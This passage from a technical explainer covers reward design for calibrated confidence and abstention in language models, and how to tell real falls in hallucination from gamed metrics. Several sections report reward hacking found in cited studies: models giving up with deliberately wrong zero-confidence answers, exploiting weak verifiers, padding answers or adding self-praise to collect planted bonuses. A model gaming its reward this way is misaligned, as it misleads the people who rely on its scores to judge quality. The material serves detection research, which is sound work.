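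A question that the model fails at the start of training may become answerable later, so a list of unanswerable questions made before training can teach the model to refuse questions it would soon have learned to answer. Repeating the forced-answer test during training avoids this problem.

Even a warranted abstention can leave a user without help. Zhang and colleagues note that models tend to do worse on topics about minority cultures and in languages with little training data. A refusal reward based on past success would therefore teach a model to refuse more of those questions. Most of these refusals would be warranted, because the model would usually be wrong if forced to answer. Reducing them would require better knowledge or better search, which changing the penalty cannot provide.

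## Can a logarithmic reward teach a model to state its uncertainty?

If a model can only answer or abstain, a user cannot distinguish a near-certain answer from one that barely cleared the threshold. A stated confidence would show the difference, provided that the figure is reliable. Let c now stand for this confidence, a number between 0 and 1, instead of the penalty for a wrong answer. The logarithmic scoring rule gives a reward of

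log c if a judge marks the answer right, and log(1 − c) if the judge marks it wrong.

With the reward log p, a classifier produces the score. Here the model writes the score itself, and the judge only rules right or wrong.

### Why the true probability earns the most

If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

E(c) = q log c + (1 − q) log(1 − c).

Its slope is

q/c − (1 − q)/(1 − c) = (q − c) / (c(1 − c)).

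The denominator is positive, so the expected reward rises while c is below q and falls once c is above it. It is therefore highest at c = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Suppose q is 0.7. Stating 0.7 earns −0.61 on average, and stating 0.99 earns −1.39. Overstating raises the reward slightly when the answer is right (−0.01 instead of −0.36) but lowers it much more when the answer is wrong (−4.61 instead of −1.20).

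Any single answer is either right or wrong, so q describes a group of answers that the model can't tell apart. If 70% of the group are right, stating 0.7 for each answer gives the highest average reward. Suppose the model then learns to split the group into two halves, one 95% right and the other 45% right. Stating 0.95 and 0.45 raises the average reward from −0.61 to −0.44. The rule rewards a model for separating good answers from bad ones, as well as for matching its average confidence to its overall accuracy.

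### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used this logarithmic reward to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model first wrote an answer and then, in a separate step, stated its confidence from 0 to 10. Training treated the answer as fixed and changed only how the model chose the confidence.

A wrong answer at confidence 10 would earn log 0, which is minus infinity. To avoid this, the method limits c to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst reward is −6.91. It then rescales the rewards to run from −1 to 1, without changing which confidence is best. With these limits and only eleven confidence levels, stating 10 earns more on average than stating 9 only if the chance of being right is above about 98%.

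The table shows calibration error and AUROC. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, measured across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
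|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.508 → 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.543 → 0.639 |

Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or higher on TriviaQA, although only 63% of its answers were right. Training did not change that accuracy. The model saw no medical or commonsense questions during training, and on the commonsense ones it became better at ranking its answers but no better calibrated.

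A separately trained probe, which reads the model's activations, had a calibration error of 0.019 on TriviaQA, slightly lower than that of the model trained with the logarithmic reward. On the medical questions, the probe's error was 0.210, nearly twice the trained model's. The reward worked less well on some other models. It reduced Qwen-2.5-3B's calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.533 to 0.148, but a probe for the same model had an error of 0.019.

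### Wrong answers at zero confidence

Holding the answers fixed matters because the logarithmic reward depends on how well the model predicts the verdict on its answer, which gives it little reason to answer well. If training can change the answers too, the model can write gibberish and easily predict that it will be marked wrong. With a stated confidence of 0.001, it then earns log 0.999, or −0.001. An attempt that is right 99% of the time, with a stated confidence of 0.99, earns −0.056 on average.

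Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this collapse in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions and state its confidence at the same time, on two sets of maths problems and two sets of questions about documents. Accuracy was 0.03% or less at every level of difficulty with the logarithmic reward alone, whereas the same model solved 95% of the easiest maths problems when rewarded only for correctness.

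One remedy is to add 1 to the reward for a right answer and give the logarithms a weight k. A right answer then earns 1 + k log c and a wrong one k log(1 − c). At the same stated confidence, being right earns more only if

1 + k log c > k log(1 − c), or log(c / (1 − c)) > −1/k.

With k = 1, this holds when c is above 0.27. For a model that states its true chance of being right, the difference between the two rewards is also the rate at which its expected reward changes with that chance. Slightly better answers therefore raise its expected reward when the chance is above 27%, but slightly worse answers raise it when the chance is below 27%.

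A chance above 27% is still not enough to make an attempt worthwhile. A certainly wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns about 0, while a well-calibrated attempt earns on average

q + k[q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)].

With k = 1, this is positive only if q is above about 0.65. At q = 0.5 it is −0.19, so the model gets more reward by giving up, even though slightly better answers would raise its reward.

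A smaller k solves the problem. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest confidence the model could express was 1/202. They set k to 1/log 202, or about 0.19, which moves the first threshold from 0.27 to 1/203, just below that minimum. Being right then earns more than being wrong at every confidence the model can state.

### Squared error instead of a logarithm

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines a correctness reward with the Brier score, a squared error that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c². The expected reward is

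2qc − c² = q² − (c − q)².

This is also highest at c = q, where it equals q², so a model with a better chance of being right always earns more. Giving up earns 0. At q = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 and stating 0.99 earns 0.41.

The Brier reward never falls below −1, so a single confident error can't dominate an update as it can with a logarithmic reward. But it hardly distinguishes between degrees of near-certainty. For a wrong answer, the Brier reward is −0.98 at a confidence of 0.99 and −1.00 at 0.9999, while the logarithmic reward is −4.6 and −9.2.

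The relative weight of correctness and calibration still matters. If the squared errors count double, a calibrated model earns q(2q − 1) on average, so giving up is better whenever q is below 0.5.

The table shows the accuracy Tan and colleagues measured after training with several rewards. The first set contains the easier third of a collection of difficult maths problems. The other sets contain questions that require two documents, with either both supplied or both removed. When the documents are removed, the model has to rely on what it already knows.

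| Reward if right / if wrong | Maths | Both documents supplied | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| log c / log(1 − c) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 + log c / log(1 − c) | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 + 0.19 log c / 0.19 log(1 − c) | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| 1 − (1 − c)² / −c² | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| 1 − 2(1 − c)² / −2c² | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |

The results mostly follow the theory. Two of the rewards added a correctness term but still made giving up worthwhile. On the document questions, both reduced accuracy by a larger proportion when the documents were missing and the model was less likely to be right. Some of its answers became "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the maths problems, accuracy fell to zero even on questions the model could have learned to solve, perhaps because giving up spread from hard questions to easier ones, as abstention does.

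The thresholds don't fully predict how a model will behave. On an easier set of maths problems, the reward with k = 1 lowered accuracy on the hardest third of questions by only 4.8 percentage points, from 32.3% to 27.5%, although most of those questions were probably well below the 65% threshold. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model will exploit such a reward.

Removing the incentive to be wrong does not guarantee good answers either. Another reward in the comparison gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. It keeps the logarithm's unlimited penalty for confident errors, and a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one. Yet accuracy was only 33.1% on the maths problems in the table. On the other sets, it was close to the accuracy from correctness-only training. The low maths score may be partly because this reward gives a weak incentive to improve.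 For a calibrated model that is right 30% of the time, one more percentage point of accuracy adds 0.0036 to this reward, compared with 0.006 for the Brier reward and 0.01 for the correctness reward.

On the easier maths set, the Brier reward and this hybrid left the model well calibrated, while training on correctness alone left it overconfident. All these experiments omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because Bereket and Leskovec had found that this step biases a model's confidence.

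### A confidence for each claim

A biography may contain thirty claims, some much more likely to be true than others, so a single confidence for the whole text is not very informative. *LoVeC* (Tan et al., 2026) extends the logarithmic reward by having the model state a confidence for every sentence. If training also changed the sentences themselves and added up their rewards, it would favour short answers, because each reward is at most 0 and an extra sentence could never raise the total.

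*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) takes a different approach, called CURE. The model reasons about a question, then lists its claims with a confidence for each. VeriScore checks the claims, and a larger model rewrites the confidences to match the verdicts, setting them above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Direct Preference Optimization then trains the original model to prefer the corrected version. Both versions contain the same claims, so the model learns only from the difference in confidence.

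A later GRPO stage improves the claims themselves. Each supported claim earns 0.4 and each unsupported one −0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being supported is above 60%. This stage doesn't update the tokens that express confidence. When the model answers a user, it can leave out claims below a chosen confidence level and show its confidence beside each of the others.

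Liu and Wang compared CURE with the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and with a model trained on the reward for precision, detail and relevance from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. On biographies, 65.9% of CURE's claims were supported, compared with 45.7% for the original model and 47.1% for the model trained on the earlier reward. The paper's headline gain of 39.9% is the relative increase from 47.1% to 65.9%. On LongFact, 90.2% of CURE's claims were supported, compared with 74.5% and 79.4% for the other two models. CURE lists its own claims, while VeriScore extracted them from the other models' answers, so some of the difference may come from how the systems divide text into claims.

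The confidences improved less than the claims did. AUROC on LongFact rose from 0.591 to 0.669, but on biographies it fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676. (For the original model, which states no confidences, Liu and Wang estimated them from token probabilities.)

They also trained claims and confidences together by adding a Brier term to the GRPO reward. Accuracy rose, but about 95% of the confidences were above 0.9. As training made more claims correct, high confidence became a safe choice for every claim. GRPO also compares whole answers that contain different claims, so differences in reward depended mostly on which claims were right and little on the confidences.

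Another weakness of the combined reward was that a model could gain by adding false claims and labelling them as false. For each claim, the combined reward added 1 − (z − c)² to the factuality reward, where z is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 if not, and c is the model's confidence. With the same penalty of 0.6 per claim, a false claim with a confidence of 0 would receive a reward of 0 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Liu and Wang don't report any model adding false claims in this way.

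### Calibrated but ignorant, or calibrated to the wrong judge

A model that guesses at random on four-option questions and always states a confidence of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated, even though its accuracy is no better than chance. The biography results include a less extreme case. The original model had a lower calibration error than CURE (0.124 against 0.189), although fewer than half of its claims were supported. Liu and Wang attribute this to the original model's uniformly low confidence, which fit its low accuracy.

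A model can also have a high AUROC without knowing much. Among the five models trained in *Rewarding Doubt*, Qwen-2.5-3B had the highest AUROC on TriviaQA (0.907) and the lowest accuracy (42%). It answered most questions incorrectly but was good at recognizing which of its answers were wrong.

The proof that honest confidence earns the most also assumes that the judge is right. The model learns to predict the judge's verdict rather than whether its answer is right. Suppose that 90% of its answers are right, but the judge rejects 20% of the right ones and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. If the model can't tell which answers the judge will get wrong, the best confidence to state is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

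Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a trivia answer as right if its word-overlap score with an accepted answer was above 0.5. "King Henry VII" therefore passes when the correct answer is "King Henry VIII", because two of the three words match. Training would reward high confidence in that mistake, and the calibration error would not reveal it, because the evaluation used the same test. A claim checker that marks a claim as unsupported whenever its search finds no evidence causes the opposite problem, because the model learns to state low confidence in true claims about obscure subjects.

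## How can a real fall in hallucination be told from a gamed metric?

A model trained on a judge's scores learns to raise those scores, and at first this usually improves its answers too. Later in training, the scores may keep rising while the quality they are meant to measure levels off or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, and a developer who tracks only the scores can't tell when it begins.

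Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model instead and called its score the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a policy on a smaller model's score, the proxy, while tracking the gold score.

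The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The peak is at log d = α/β − 1. By this formula, the gold score is back at its starting value when d is 2.72 times as large as at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher.

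A proxy can exaggerate an improvement without causing a decline. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each point gained on the proxy still brings half a point of gold on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to the policy producing text unlike the proxy's training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization more narrowly, covering only the stage where a higher proxy score means a lower true score.

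The gold score also came from a model, so the experiment measures only the proxy's errors in predicting that model. Gao and colleagues point out that the labels themselves can differ from what people want, a problem their experiment leaves out. A hallucination metric can have both problems.

### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms. A language model, the verifier, judged whether each criterion was met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

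Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Others used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The panel played no part in training.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these errors, but they were of much the same kinds. Both verifiers credited two-part criteria when the answer met only one part, inferred statements that the answer never made, and accepted text on the right topic in place of the specific claim.

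HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

The strong verifier did not solve the whole problem. The panel compared medical answers from the model trained with this verifier with the starting model's answers. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Its answers nearly tripled in length. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something,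 and less than 9% rewarded avoiding something.

Part of this reversal may come from the instructions for judging without a rubric, which were to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. An answer that triples in length with the same error rate would therefore lose points for factual correctness. On HealthBench questions, where answers became only 1.7 times as long, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. Each setting had only one training run, and no people took part in these comparisons.

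### What carries over to hallucination metrics

Mahmoud and colleagues did not test a hallucination metric, so applying their results to one is an inference. That inference is strongest for verifier errors, because a claim checker also gives a yes-or-no verdict on each item and can make the same mistakes, such as accepting a claim just because a passage covers the same topic.

A faithfulness score probably favours short answers, whereas a rubric that mostly rewards inclusion favours long ones. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), training on an entailment score made summaries shorter and less specific. Combining several reward models didn't prevent this, because they shared that preference.

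When answers to the same medical question met more of the criteria that called for including something, they tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher share of false claims. Factual precision measures only the share, so it would barely change, even though a patient would read more errors.

### Wrong verdicts and missing measurements

A metric can mislead because it misjudges claims or because it measures too little. Suppose an article says thieves took two paintings and left three behind. A checker that accepts "thieves took three paintings" has misjudged the claim, and a more accurate checker would fix the problem. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tests for such errors by adding a neutral phrase, such as "the document discusses", to a summary and rescoring it. The phrase adds no facts, so a higher score would mean that the metric responds to wording.

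*Core* (2024) gives an example of a metric that measures too little. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times has perfect factual precision. The checker judges all ten claims correctly, so a better checker would give the same score. *Core* instead counts only informative, unrepeated claims.

A developer can find out which problem a metric has by rescoring the same outputs with a more accurate checker and the same formula. If the improvement shrinks, the original checker was wrong about some claims. If it remains but readers still prefer the old answers, the formula leaves out something they value. Both can happen at once. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the strong verifier more than halved the loss of overall quality on medical questions and reduced it by about four-fifths on science questions. Gaps in the rubrics may explain the remaining loss, but perhaps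 not all of it, because the strong verifier still made some errors.

### Finding where the decline begins

The size of the gap between two judges' scores is poor evidence of gaming, because one judge may be stricter. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, look instead for scores that move in opposite directions. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had the training judge and a stronger judge grade it every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness can't cause this, but a stronger judge that penalizes a style the model is adopting could, so Yang and colleagues also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as met.

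Ignoring a random part of each rubric at every step kept any shortcut from earning a reward every time and reduced the decline. On science questions, leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score that the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without this change. A single entailment score has no separate criteria to leave out, so the method would suit only a hallucination reward with several parts.

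In an ordinary training run, nobody knows the true quality of the answers or when gaming began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made both easier to observe by adding a known flaw to the judge. Their reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The four features they used were particular words, friendly closing phrases, praise for the answer itself and a fixed layout. They measured quality by the ordinary score alone.

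They dated the onset of gaming to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature had both crossed their thresholds. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. Training Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical tasks led to gaming in six of eight settings, with onsets from step 68 to step 478. Self-praise on the medical task lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 before training to 36.1, while training without a planted flaw raised it to 47.4.

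The model generally exploited a feature sooner when good answers already tended to have it early in training. Copying and brevity often accompany faithful answers from the start, so a faithfulness reward might reinforce both early, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

They then built a detector, a language-model agent that could read and analyse samples from any step. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. Its best version detected gaming in all six runs and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. A general coding agent running Claude Opus was off by 46 steps on average, including an error of 180 in one run. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps missed the gaming in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores didn't reduce the misses.

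All six runs contained gaming, so these results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. The detector was also less reliable at explaining the gaming than at dating it. In the run with friendly closing phrases, its date was only 7 steps off, but it attributed the gaming to padding with comments about the answer. Each run had a single planted flaw that added something visible to the text, so the results don't show whether the detector would notice omissions.

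To find when a model started using a suspected shortcut, Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the shortcut at widely spaced training steps, finding where it becomes more common, and then reading more answers from around that point. Checking only the first and last versions of the model is not enough. In one run, an early version of the agent did little more than that and put the start at step 631 instead of 116.

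Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood, relative to the likelihood with the rubric, peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score in all four runs. A version for hallucination might replace the rubric with instructions to state only supported facts, but this would need testing.

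### An audit

An audit should report each measure separately, because a combined score can hide a loss of factual support. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a medical model to give correct final answers and rated it on five qualities. The average rose from 3.42 to 3.65 because correctness, relevance and consistency improved, even though factual support fell by 0.43 points.

The table shows hypothetical results for a model that answers questions from supplied documents. The hallucination rate is the share of claims marked as unsupported. Every question has an answer in the documents, and the per-answer figures exclude abstentions.

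| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, checker used in training | 20% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate, different checker | 21% | 17% |
| Hallucination rate, human check | 25% | 20% |
| Supported claims per answer, human check | 15 | 8 |
| Unsupported claims per answer, human check | 5 | 2 |
| Words per answer | 300 | 130 |
| Claims in copied sentences | 10% | 50% |
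| Abstentions on answerable questions | 2% | 20% |
| Win rate against the starting model | 50% | 34% |

The hallucination rate halved when measured with the training checker but fell by only a fifth when measured by people. If everything the checker flagged was a real error, it caught four of the five errors in an average answer before training but only half of the errors afterwards. Had it kept catching four-fifths of them, the checker's new rate would have been 16%. The model's remaining errors are harder for this checker to catch.

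Copying accounts for the improvement that people did find. If none of the errors were in copied sentences, the model made 5 errors in 18 claims of its own (28%) before training and 2 in 5 (40%) afterwards, so it became less accurate in its own words. A fuller test would be a comparison with a control that copies just as much, like the comparison Ladhak and colleagues made. More copying isn't always a fault, though. Pham and colleagues mention a method that trains models to copy more so that they hallucinate less.

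The model's average answer also contains fewer supported claims, 8 instead of 15, and the model declines ten times as many questions. With declined questions included, the average falls from 14.7 supported claims per question to 6.4. The forced-answer test would show how many of the declined questions the model could have answered usefully. The low win rate suggests that the lost detail matters to readers, but the judge's instructions need checking because they can favour either long or short answers.

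If training had really halved the error rate, people might have found 17.5 supported claims and 2.5 unsupported ones in an answer of the same length, with little change in copying or abstention.

The second checker is most useful if it works differently from the first and played no part in training. Meta's researchers kept their training and evaluation judges separate, whereas INS-S1's reported hallucination rate came from its own reward metric. But a second checker can't replace human raters. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six sets of hallucination metrics on text from 37 models and found that the metrics often didn't match human judgments. Human raters also accepted far fewer of Roit and colleagues' news summaries than the entailment classifier did.

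Human checks need a large sample. For a fall in the hallucination rate from 25% to 20% to be about twice its standard error, people would have to check roughly 530 claims from each version of the model, and more if errors cluster within answers. Few developers could do this every 20 steps. Measuring length, copying and abstention throughout training takes little effort, and people can then check the versions around the point where those figures start to change.
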